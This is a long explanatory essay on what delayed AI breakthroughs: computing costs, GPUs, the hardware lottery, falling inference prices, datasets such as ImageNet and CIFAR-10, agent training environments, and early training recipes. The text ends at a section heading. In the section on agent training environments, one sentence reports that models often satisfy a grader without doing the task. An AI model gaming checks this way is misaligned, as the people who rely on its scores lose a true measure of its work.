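The available alternatives limit V. A bank will not pay more to have a machine read a cheque than to have a clerk read it, however ingenious the machine is.

Suppose that at publication the job costs G times too much. Hardware prices then fall at a rate of g a year, and better methods reduce the number of operations at a rate of a. After t years the cost is G × e^(−(g + a)t) times V, so the wait is

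t = ln(G) / (g + a)

A hypothetical job costs 1,000 times too much. If hardware prices halve every two years, they fall at a yearly rate g of ln(2)/2, or 0.35. If better methods halve the required operations every 16 months, the yearly rate a is 0.52. The wait is then ln(1,000)/(g + a), or 6.9/0.87, which is about 8 years. It would be 20 years with cheaper hardware alone and 13 with better methods alone.

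With these numbers, one person could truthfully claim that better methods saved 12 years, and another that cheaper hardware saved 5, although the whole wait lasted only 8. The wait grows with the logarithm of G, so a job that starts out 10,000 times too expensive takes only 2.7 years longer to become affordable than one that starts out 1,000 times too expensive.

V, the most a customer would pay, can also change. If a rival product is getting cheaper, so that V halves every four years, the wait in the example grows from 8 years to 10. The makers of DUV 248 lithography machines faced this problem because older machines improved while the makers waited for a resist.

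Real rates are hard to estimate precisely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu that the computing needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, the photograph-recognition test, halved every nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of four to 25 months. In the example, nine months would mean a wait of about five and a half years, and the interval would give a range from under three years to just over ten. The estimate covers the years after 2012, when many people were working on the problem. In the 1990s, when most researchers had given up on neural networks, *a* was presumably much lower, and a technique that nobody is improving becomes affordable only as hardware gets cheaper. Shortages, like those of chips and power in 2026, can also push prices up for a while and make *g* negative.

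### Why graphics chips made such a difference

The price of an operation also depends on how well the chip suits the calculation. In a neural network, a layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights. To process one image, the computer multiplies each weight by one input, so it fetches a million numbers from memory to do a million multiplications. The channel from memory to the central processing unit (CPU), the main chip in an ordinary computer, is narrow, so the CPU spends much of its time waiting for these numbers. Computer scientists call this the von Neumann bottleneck.

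Processing images in batches of 100 lets the computer fetch each weight once and use it 100 times. The calculation becomes a multiplication of two matrices (grids of numbers), which breaks down into many small, independent sums. A CPU has only a few cores, each designed to run complicated sequences of instructions quickly, while a graphics chip can divide the sums among hundreds of simpler units and has a faster connection to its own memory.

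Hooker cites attempts from 2004 onwards to run neural networks on graphics chips. At first, programmers had to write their calculations as drawing tasks. In late 2006 Nvidia released CUDA, a platform for writing short programs that run directly on the chip's units. According to Understanding AI, few people wanted it. Downloads peaked in 2009 and fell for the next three years, and investors thought Nvidia had wasted its money.

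Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng measured the advantage of graphics chips in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009). They trained deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled data. For large networks, their graphics chip was up to 70 times as fast as a dual-core CPU. It cut the training time for a network with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day. For sparse coding, another method, the chip was only 5 to 15 times as fast. Such a speed-up matters to research even before anyone has a product in mind, because a researcher who gets each result in a day instead of three weeks can try hundreds of ideas a year rather than about 17.

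In *Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Dan Ciresan and colleagues trained plain networks, without convolution, using ordinary backpropagation on a graphics card. The card ran the training about 40 times as fast as a CPU. Their best network misread 35 of the 10,000 digits in the standard test, a record at the time. This is good evidence for the hardware explanation, because the training algorithm was more than twenty years old. But the team also stretched and rotated the training images to produce a constant supply of new ones, and other methods already recognized digits very well.

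A third comparison involves a much larger network, with a billion connections. In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained it on 16,000 CPU cores, and one of its units came to respond to cats' faces. Hooker notes that a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four graphics chips, but those figures seem to describe a single machine. The later paper, by Adam Coates and colleagues, reports training a network of that size on three machines with four graphics chips each, or twelve in all. That is still far less hardware than Le's team used, but the two teams also used different software and different connections between machines, so the chips don't explain the whole saving.

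The Google network also shows that Hooker exaggerates when she writes that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks of many layers on CPUs. A company with a thousand spare computers could do it, and the obstacle for everyone else was the price.

Victor Lee and colleagues at Intel disputed the size of the advantage in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (2010). They argued that many comparisons set carefully tuned graphics code against poorly tuned CPU code. When they tuned both for a range of common calculations, an Nvidia card was on average only 2.5 times as fast as the CPU. Intel sold CPUs and so had an interest in this conclusion, and the average covers many calculations that suit graphics chips less well than neural networks do. Still, the objection about tuning is sound, and it applies to any reported speed-up over an ordinary CPU program.

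The dispute matters because the size of the speed-up determines how much time graphics chips saved. If a graphics card costs about as much as a CPU, and the price of CPU operations halves every two years, a 40-fold speed-up saves more than ten years of waiting, while a 2.5-fold speed-up saves less than three.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term *hardware lottery* for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. In the affordability condition, p therefore differs between techniques. Two ideas may need the same number of operations, but the chips available at the time perform one idea's operations more cheaply.

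On her account, neural networks lagged behind other approaches for decades because chips designed for them were too expensive to develop. A new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years to develop. General-purpose chips were improving so quickly that a specialised design could be out of date soon after it was finished. Several groups built neural-network chips in the 1990s, but there was no consumer market to fund the next version. Video games provided that market for graphics chips.

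The Ring Array Processor of 1989 was built in Berkeley to train neural networks for speech recognition, although Hooker lists it among the machines designed for logic programming. It trained networks unusually fast for its time, and they did about as well as the standard speech systems but did not displace them. A faster machine was evidently not enough in that case, though it was still very slow compared with the graphics cards of 2009.

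The lottery may now be working against other ideas, such as capsule networks. Hinton and two colleagues proposed them in 2017 to correct some weaknesses of convolutional networks, including their trouble with rotated objects. Hooker cites a 2019 paper by two Google researchers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, who found that code for training capsule networks runs reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on graphics chips and other accelerators. Capsule networks therefore cost more to try, though this doesn't show that they would have beaten convolutional networks on suitable chips.

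Researchers can also improve their chances of success by adapting an idea to the chip. Alex Krizhevsky, who built the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, split it between two graphics cards because it was too big for one card's memory. Some of the progress credited to cheap hardware comes from knowing how to use it.

Hooker's dates for backpropagation need some correction. She writes that researchers invented it in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988, which puts four decades between the first paper and the use of graphics chips. Her source for 1963 is a paper by Steinbuch and Piske about learning matrices, a kind of associative memory that did not use backpropagation in the modern sense. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has written several histories of the field, credits the modern method to Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis, with forerunners in control theory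 from 1960. Linnainmaa's 1976 article came out of that thesis. The paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams appeared in 1986, the date Understanding AI also gives, and was reprinted in 1988.

The delay until 2012 was 49 years if counted from 1963, 42 years from 1970 and 26 years from 1986. The starting date also changes the explanation for the delay. Linnainmaa was studying how rounding errors accumulate in a calculation, and for about a decade hardly anyone connected his method with neural networks. The delay in the 1970s was therefore partly due to missing understanding, though the computers of the time would also have limited what people could do with the connection.

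### Cheques and photographs

If the price of computing held neural networks back, they should have been used first for the jobs that needed the least computing. Their first job was reading cheques, which needed little. According to Cade Metz's *Genius Makers*, as quoted by Understanding AI, LeCun's system at one point read more than 10 per cent of all cheques deposited in the United States.

LeCun's 1989 network had about 65,000 connections, so reading one digit took about 65,000 multiplications. His team ran the finished network on a signal-processing chip that could do 12.5 million multiplications and additions a second, enough in principle to read nearly 200 digits. The whole system, which also had to capture and resize each image, read more than ten digits a second.

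The job did not require great accuracy either. According to *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Haffner, 1998), banks considered a cheque reader economically viable if it could read half the cheques with less than 1 per cent errors and leave the rest to clerks.

Photographs required far more computing. The winning network of 2012 needed about 700 million multiplications per image, so LeCun's chip would have taken nearly a minute to classify one picture. Krizhevsky trained the network with about 90 passes through 1.2 million images, and training on an image takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as classifying it. The 1989 chip would have needed almost six centuries to do this. Krizhevsky's two gaming cards, which had a combined peak speed about 125,000 times as high, finished in five to six days.

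A 125,000-fold increase in 23 years is 17 doublings. At one doubling every two years, computing would have become only about 3,000 times faster, and the same training run would have taken around eight months. These rough figures, based on peak speeds, suggest how much the move to graphics chips sped up training. The team could have waited eight months for one run, but it needed many runs to find settings that worked, and few people would have spent years on a method that most of their colleagues had dismissed.

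The hardware explanation is very strong for photographs in 1989 but weaker for the last few years before 2012. Even with faster computers, people might not have known how to train such a network, because some of the difficulties had nothing to do with speed.

### What it costs to use a finished model

If training a model costs F, the model gives Q answers in its lifetime, and inference costs c per answer, the developer has to earn at least F/Q + c per answer to break even. For a model that costs $100 million to train and gives ten billion answers, training adds one cent to the cost of each answer. The more people use a model, the more its inference cost determines which jobs it can do profitably.

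Language models process text in tokens, which are short words or chunks of a few letters, and vendors charge by the million tokens. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports a calculation from Stanford's AI Index 2025. For a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, the price per million tokens fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a drop of more than 280-fold. If hardware prices halved every two years, they would have fallen by about half over the same period.

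Other estimates range widely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that the token price of reaching fixed scores on six benchmarks fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score, and 40-fold a year for GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions. It warned that the fastest falls were also the most recent and might not last. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that prices fell about 600-fold over 2020–2026, but that they halve only every 1.10 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. These halving times don't hold ability fixed, however, because a cheap model in 2026 can do much more than a cheap model in 2023.

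In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the price of a whole benchmark run rather than the price per token. They collected old price lists from the Internet Archive and multiplied each model's prices by the number of tokens it used on tests of science, mathematics and programming. Using only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, they estimated that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year from April 2024 to November 2025. The fall was slower by almost a factor of two when they included all models.

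The highest of these rates comes from Epoch AI's token prices. Gundlach and colleagues say their own rate is lower because they counted the extra tokens that newer models use, had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, and left out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

Epoch AI has since made a similar calculation itself. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell by a factor of 13 each year. In their main example, an OpenAI model released in January 2025 could score 75 per cent on a science test for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. They say the price of AI fell six times as fast as the price of computing, but the computing prices in their comparison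 stop in 2001, as Tom's Hardware points out in *The price of AI is crashing*.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall in price. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single measure of capability and estimated the price of a token at constant capability across the whole market. That price fell about 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. The average listed price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole fall came from new models that were more capable for about the same price. Half of the fall happened in February and September 2025, and there was none from January to July 2026.

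The differences matter greatly when an AI model can already do a job, but at 100 times what a customer would pay. The last column shows the wait, calculated with the formula.

| Estimate | What has a price | Period | Annual fall | Wait for a job 100 times too expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Token, at a fixed score | Three years to 2025 | 9- to 900-fold | 8 months to 2.1 years |
| Roodman and Bye | Benchmark question, at a fixed score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
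| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark run, at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold | 2 to 2.9 years |
| Zhu | Token, at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold | 9 years |

A firm with one fixed job can buy the cheapest model that does it, which is a reason to prefer the estimates based on a fixed score. But this cannot explain the whole difference between the estimates, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above the median capability of January 2025, and its token price fell by only 37 per cent a year. Another reason may be that prices fall fastest for new abilities. Roodman and Bye find that the yearly fall in the cost of a given score is 75-fold at first and 4.7-fold two years later. In the data of Gundlach and colleagues, the yearly fall was 31-fold for the highest band of science scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. A forecast that extends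 the early rate will therefore be too optimistic about any job whose cost still has to fall a long way.

Prices are also an imperfect guide to the cost of computing. Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy. Gundlach and colleagues partly avoid this problem by looking separately at models whose weights are public. Any company can run these, so competition should keep their price close to cost. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they estimate that better methods cut prices about 3-fold a year. In the example with G = 1,000, that rate of improvement would shorten the wait from eight years to under five if hardware prices still halved every two years.

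### Why a cheaper token can mean a dearer task

The price of attempting a task is the price of a token multiplied by the number of tokens the attempt takes. If the token price falls by 40 per cent while the number of tokens doubles, the attempt costs 20 per cent more. If the model succeeds only half the time and the customer pays for the failures, each success costs, on average, twice as much as an attempt.

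The number of tokens rose sharply with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that spending more on running these models makes them more accurate. Developers have spent more to reach higher scores, and Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. On the science test, they associate roughly half of the measured progress with higher spending. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

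Newer models can cost more even when the vendor cuts a price. Anthropic reduced Claude Fable 5.1's fee for storing reusable prompts by 75 per cent. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026), an average task in one set of tests still cost $3.69, up from $3.14 for the previous version, because the new model produced more expensive reasoning and answers.

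Customers also give cheaper models bigger jobs. In an example from IMD (2026), a business school, the price of a unit of AI work falls from a dollar to ten cents, but the job grows from one unit to fifty, so the bill rises from one dollar to five. Uber spent its whole AI budget for 2026 in four months after a coding tool spread to 5,000 engineers. The tool may still have been affordable, because the affordability condition applies to each task separately and a larger bill may cover more valuable work.

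Jobs that a 2024 model did well enough have become much cheaper, but jobs that only the newest models can do may cost more per attempt than the hardest jobs of 2024 did. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, benchmarks cover the first kind of job better, and developers may tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which the Epoch AI study calls "benchmark-maxxing".

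Zhu could not tell whether the price per task was rising or falling across the market as a whole. Three estimates of the yearly change in the logarithm of the price ranged from −0.48 to +0.79, and every interval included zero. The only token counts available came from July or August 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model had used the same number of tokens in every earlier month. The paper's first version included a result for the price per task, which Zhu withdrew in the revision. A reliable estimate would need monthly token counts for the same tasks.

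## Whether data was the missing part

In 1990, nobody could have trained the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, even with cheaper computing, because nobody had 1.2 million labelled photographs. Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, suspects that similar shortages of data delayed many of the best-known advances in AI. In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short essay for Edge, he uses six of these advances as evidence.

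### Six advances

For each advance, Wissner-Gross counted the years since someone had published the main algorithm and the years since the main dataset had become available.

| Advance | Algorithm | Age in years | Dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Wall Street Journal articles and other texts, read aloud | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
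| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
| Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents, from Wikipedia and elsewhere | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies photographs, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet contest images | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment | 2 |
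| Average | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

His averages of about 18 years and under 3 years are correct. He infers that useful algorithms often lie unused in the literature until someone collects the right data. He adds that researchers neglect data collection because algorithms bring more attention and funding, and that prioritizing datasets might speed up breakthroughs tenfold.

### Problems with the comparison

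Wissner-Gross dates each algorithm by an early ancestor but each dataset by the version the team used. GoogLeNet's design was new in 2014, and DeepMind first described its deep version of Q-learning in 2013, the year the Atari environment came out. If he had dated datasets by their ancestors too, Watson's would have been 40 years old, because it included texts from Project Gutenberg, which began in 1971.

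This method makes any input that people keep updating look new. The graphics cards Krizhevsky used to win the ImageNet contest had gone on sale in late 2010, less than two years earlier. ImageNet was already three years old when he won, so the same reasoning would make the chips the missing part.

The table leaves out hardware, although Deep Blue could examine up to 200 million positions a second using 480 chips that IBM had designed for chess. By Wissner-Gross's dates, the collection of games had been available since 1991, so IBM could already have used it in February 1996, when an earlier version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov. For the rematch, IBM redesigned the chip, more than doubled the number of chips, and added chess knowledge with a grandmaster's help.

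Sometimes people collected the data because the method was ready. The US military's research agency paid for the Wall Street Journal recordings so that groups with working speech recognizers could train and compare them on a larger vocabulary. A dataset made for an existing method will appear shortly before the result, even if it was never hard to make.

In the Atari case, DeepMind's program created its own data by playing old video games, instead of learning from an existing dataset. The games ran in software called the Arcade Learning Environment, and the program played each one for the equivalent of about 38 days. The games dated from the 1970s and 1980s, so what DeepMind needed was fast computers and a stable way to combine Q-learning with a deep network.

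The speech row is also doubtful, because Wissner-Gross describes the 1994 result as human-level recognition of spontaneous speech, but the speakers were reading a newspaper aloud. Microsoft researchers did not claim to match human transcribers on telephone conversations until 2016.

All six cases are also successes. A fair test of the claim would have to count the datasets that led to nothing within three years, and nobody seems to have counted them.

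The evidence supports a weaker claim, that data was one of the missing parts. Google's translation system, Watson and the photograph networks all needed collections of text or images that had not existed, or had been far smaller, ten years earlier. Wissner-Gross also suggested that, with the right training data, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to pass standard human examinations within a few years. Language models passed many such examinations by 2023, and much of the text they learned from had been on the web for years. But they used the transformer, a network design Google researchers published in 2017, and far more computing than anyone had used when he wrote.

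### How ImageNet was made

Fei-Fei Li built ImageNet because she thought computer vision lacked data. She had already made a dataset, Caltech 101, with 9,000 images in 101 categories, and had checked the pictures herself over a few months. Her algorithms worked better with it. When she moved to Princeton in January 2007, she decided to build a dataset covering every kind of object people commonly encounter.

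Understanding AI reports that Li started from WordNet, a database of 140,000 words, and removed verbs, adjectives and intangible nouns such as "truth", which left about 22,000 words for countable things. An image search engine supplied candidate pictures for each word, and a person then had to confirm what each picture contained. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take Princeton undergraduates more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for pay, cut the time to two years.

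Three people looked at each of the 14 million pictures in the final collection, making 42 million judgements. At two seconds each, that is about 23,000 hours, or nearly 12 years of full-time work, excluding the pictures they rejected. Li remembers her laboratory's finances being on a "knife-edge" throughout.

ImageNet itself depended on tools that had only recently become available. Mechanical Turk was a couple of years old, and image search was not much older. The project also needed someone who believed in it. A mentor told Li that she had taken the idea too far, and she says that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data". The photographs were missing partly through a lack of insight, because almost nobody expected them to be worth the trouble.

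Data was not the last missing part, because the ImageNet dataset was available for three years before anyone combined it with the right method and chips. Li released it in 2009 and turned part of it into a contest in 2010. Eleven teams entered, and the winner used support vector machines, an older method that was then more popular than neural networks. It did only slightly better than existing systems. The 2011 winner used the same method and barely improved on that result, and Li began to wonder whether her critics had been right. In 2012, Krizhevsky's neural network beat the 2011 result by ten percentage points.

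### CIFAR-10, a dataset that fitted the hardware

Krizhevsky's network also benefited from a far smaller collection of pictures, CIFAR-10, named after the Canadian research institute that funded Hinton's group. *How small is big enough?* (Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez, 2025) traces its history. Other researchers had used search engines to gather 80 million tiny images, but the labels were unreliable. In August 2008 Hinton had the students at a summer school sort some of these images by hand, which produced 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes.

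CIFAR-10 was about the same size as the standard set of handwritten digits and had the same number of classes. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, told Souza and his colleagues that researchers could therefore use the same kinds of network on real photographs. CIFAR-100, a companion set with 100 classes and only 600 pictures in each, was much harder and had less influence.

CIFAR-10's small size made experiments quick. Each picture consists of about 3,000 numbers, compared with 150,000 for the pictures Krizhevsky's ImageNet network took in, and there are 50,000 training pictures instead of 1.2 million. One pass through the data therefore involves about 1/1,200 as many numbers. If training time fell in proportion, Krizhevsky's five-to-six-day run would take about seven minutes. Bengio says researchers used CIFAR-10 to discover tricks for training deeper networks, and Krizhevsky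 then applied them to ImageNet. Rob Fergus, who helped with the labelling program, doubts the 2012 paper would have happened without CIFAR-10.

These interviews are better evidence than the paper's statistics. In a survey, 76 per cent of 295 respondents called CIFAR-10 very or extremely important to deep learning, but all of them had mentioned a CIFAR dataset in their own work. Souza and colleagues also analysed 28,393 papers and found that those using CIFAR-10 received more academic citations in the early years and more patent citations later. But they removed the 23 most-cited papers as outliers, so the analysis excludes the breakthroughs whose timing is in question. They also put the time a laptop needs to reach human accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 230 days in one place and about ten seconds in another.

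CIFAR-10 was mainly a laboratory tool that let researchers gain insight with the computers they had. With much faster computers, they could have experimented on larger pictures from the start.

### "No new ideas, only new datasets"

Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, a 2025 essay, extends the argument to language models. It matches four breakthroughs with four sources of data. Deep networks learned from ImageNet and transformers from the text of the web. Chatbots learned from people's ratings of their answers, and reasoning models from verifiers, programs such as compilers and calculators that can check an answer. The author thinks the underlying methods all existed by the 1990s. He also describes researchers who spent about a year adjusting a rival to the transformer until it did equally well on the same data.

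But some of these sources were not new either. Programmers have had compilers since the 1950s, and the web was more than 20 years old when Google published the transformer. The models that could learn from these sources were new. The rival's success after a year of adjustments suggests that one good modern design can replace another, but it doesn't show that a design from the 1990s would have been enough.

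### Is algorithmic progress really data progress?

Forecasters usually define algorithmic progress as the improvement that remains after they account for growth in computing. If a new model matches an old one with a tenth of the training compute, they record a tenfold gain. Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of this remainder comes from better training data. His main example is Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3. He considers its design practically identical to that of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, and he thinks it performs far better because Alibaba trained it on much more text that resembled the tasks in the tests.

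Beren admits that he is relying on experience and has no detailed evidence. He proposes training old and new designs on both old and new data, using the same amount of computing each time.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment in which the team took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models using the combinations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a filtered selection from the whole web. The team tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

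Better data reduced the computing needed for a given test score 12-fold over the six years, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The team's figure for both together is 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. If the two gains were independent, the combined reduction would be about 44-fold, so they seem to overlap a good deal when measured in computing, although the team found little interaction when it compared test scores.

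The largest models in the experiment used 10^19 arithmetic operations, at least a million times fewer than leading models use. Small models have limited capacity, so they probably benefit more from careful filtering of low-quality text, while strict filtering would leave a large model with too little text. Many design improvements matter mainly because they keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that can't be seen in small runs. The results also depend on the choice of test. The Pile, a later collection that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because the test questions were in ordinary English prose.

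Even if the 12-fold figure holds for large models, it doesn't mean that a lack of data was holding AI back. Most of the newer collections are selections from Common Crawl, a free web archive that dates from 2008. The gain came largely from learning which pages to keep and how to extract their text. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat*, thinks this know-how has mattered more than the growth of the web, which would mean that much "data progress" came from better understanding.

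There is also evidence that methods matter more than Beren suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gain in efficiency since 2012 to a few changes in design and training whose benefits grow with scale. The researchers measured how well models predict a fixed sample of text and did not vary the training data, so their result cannot settle the dispute. One of them, Alex Fogelson, has said they do not claim that data explains the part of the gain left unexplained by the methods they studied.

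Image recognition allows another comparison, because the ImageNet test stayed the same for years. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes how Erdil and Besiroglu tried to separate the effects of algorithms, data and computing across about a hundred vision models. They estimated that better algorithms halved the computing needed for the same performance every nine months. That is a 2.5-fold gain a year, compared with 1.24-fold for model recipes in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment.

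Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that data and scale-dependent methods both matter but neither fully accounts for the measured gains. It notes that estimates of those gains remain high in studies that try to exclude models trained on other models' output, which is hard to explain if data caused most of the improvement. But models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that need larger scale.

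### Buying practice for agents

AI companies now pay for data that resembles the Atari environment more than ImageNet. They use it to train agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. A training environment might include a copy of a spreadsheet program, tasks such as making a table of revenue by region, and a grader that scores the results. The model attempts each task many times, and training reinforces what it did in the high-scoring attempts.

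For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people in this business. Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that an AI developer spends about $2,400 on computing for every task it trains on. By that estimate, the task often costs less than the computing, though Mechanize benefits if customers conclude that cheap tasks waste expensive computing.

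Total spending is uncertain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC, an investment firm, estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic actually spends tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expects this to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even $1 billion would be small beside the roughly $19 billion OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

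Spending on human expertise is larger. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) cites a PitchBook analyst's estimate that the business of having experts grade and correct AI models is worth at least $17 billion. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that Mercor, which has tens of thousands of these experts, is also moving into training environments.

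The people Barber and Denain interviewed said that experts are fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work is hard, and models often find ways to satisfy a grader without doing the task. They did not see money as the main limit on supply. The tasks also have to suit the model, because training has nothing to compare if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time. An environment that is useful in 2026 might therefore have been useless to a 2020 model, which would have failed every time. Supplying this data earlier would have shortened the wait very little.

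### Robots

Robots need data that the web mostly doesn't contain. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes between too few examples, poor-quality examples, and gaps in coverage, where the data leave out a skill entirely. Its examples of missing coverage include operating factory machines. Millions of videos show people using their hands, but they don't record the forces involved or the motor commands a robot would need to do the same.

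Collecting those records is slow. Google used 13 robots for 17 months to gather about 130,000 demonstrations for its 2022 system RT-1. The supply has since grown, and in November 2025 the robotics company Generalist said it had 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation. That is still little compared with video. According to a figure quoted by Freethink, people upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, a rate that would match Generalist's collection in nine hours.

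Robots would produce such data while doing their jobs, but few customers will buy them until they work well. Carmakers have partly avoided this problem because people buy the cars that record the driving.

The size of the shortage also depends on the learning method. Forethought expects that future AI systems could discover a method that needs no more examples than a person does, and that companies could then gather enough data for most jobs within months. It argues that learning methods carry over well between tasks, citing AlphaZero, which used the same method to master chess and Go. Nobody has yet found a method that needs so few examples, which is partly why today's robots need thousands of hours of practice, while a new warehouse worker learns to stack shelves in a shift or two.

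## What still had to be understood

Researchers may lack a method, such as a way for robots to learn from a handful of examples, or they may lack knowledge about a method they already have. The best argument for missing understanding starts with the second case. Backpropagation was well known by 1990, but people who tried it on networks with many layers usually got poor results.

The *principle* of a technique is the reason it could work at all. Backpropagation supplied the principle for training networks of several layers. The *recipe* consists of the settings and design choices that make training succeed, such as the size of the random starting weights. Researchers worked out much of the recipe for deep networks between 2006 and 2015. Knowing that *more scale will pay* means having good reason to expect a much larger model to justify its cost. Developers of language models had little firm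 evidence of this before 2020.

### Why deep networks would not train

At each layer on its way back to the input, backpropagation multiplies an error signal by the weights and by the slope of the activation function, the curve that turns a unit's weighted input z into its output. The usual curve for many years was the sigmoid:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function's slope is 0.25 at z = 0 and smaller everywhere else. In a chain of ten sigmoid units with weights of 1, the error signal sent back during training shrinks to at most 0.25^10, or about one millionth of its original size, so the first layers hardly learn. This is the *vanishing gradient* problem, which Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, analysed in his 1991 diploma thesis. Larger weights can offset the shrinkage, but they also produce larger inputs, and at z = 5 the slope is only 0.007.

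Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, trained networks with up to five hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 1,000 units each. With sigmoid activations, training quickly pushed the outputs of the last hidden layer to nearly 0, where the sigmoid curve is flat, and this blocked the training signal to the layers below. A network with four hidden layers slowly recovered, but one with five never did.

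They also found a fault in the usual starting weights. When a signal passes through a layer with n inputs, its variance changes by a factor of about n × v, where v is the variance of the weights and the activation function has a slope near 1. Researchers usually drew the weights at random between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives v = 1/(3n) and a factor of 1/3. Over ten layers, the typical size of the signal falls about 240-fold. Glorot and Bengio instead set

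v = 2 / (n_in + n_out)

where n_in and n_out are the widths of the layers on either side. If the widths are equal, the factor is 1 and the signal keeps its size. In that case, the whole remedy is to make the starting weights 1.7 times as large.

The table shows the percentage of test pictures that networks with five hidden layers got wrong. Tanh is a curve like the sigmoid, but it is centred on zero and has a slope of up to 1. The shapes were artificial pictures of one or two triangles, parallelograms or ellipses. There were nine possible combinations, so guessing would be wrong about 89 per cent of the time.

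| Curve and starting weights | Shapes | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, usual weights | 82.6 | 2.2 | 57.3 | 70.7 |
| Tanh, usual weights | 27.2 | 1.8 | 55.9 | 70.6 |
| Tanh, new weights | 15.6 | 1.6 | 52.9 | 68.6 |

The recipe helped enormously with the shapes but only slightly with real photographs. These networks did not use convolution and had little training data, and better starting weights could not make up for that.

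Part of this recipe had been published in 1998. *Efficient BackProp*, a chapter by LeCun and three colleagues, recommended starting weights with a variance of 1/n, which has the same effect when the layers are equally wide. Twelve years later, Glorot and Bengio still described the worse rule as commonly used.

### Rectifiers and shortcuts

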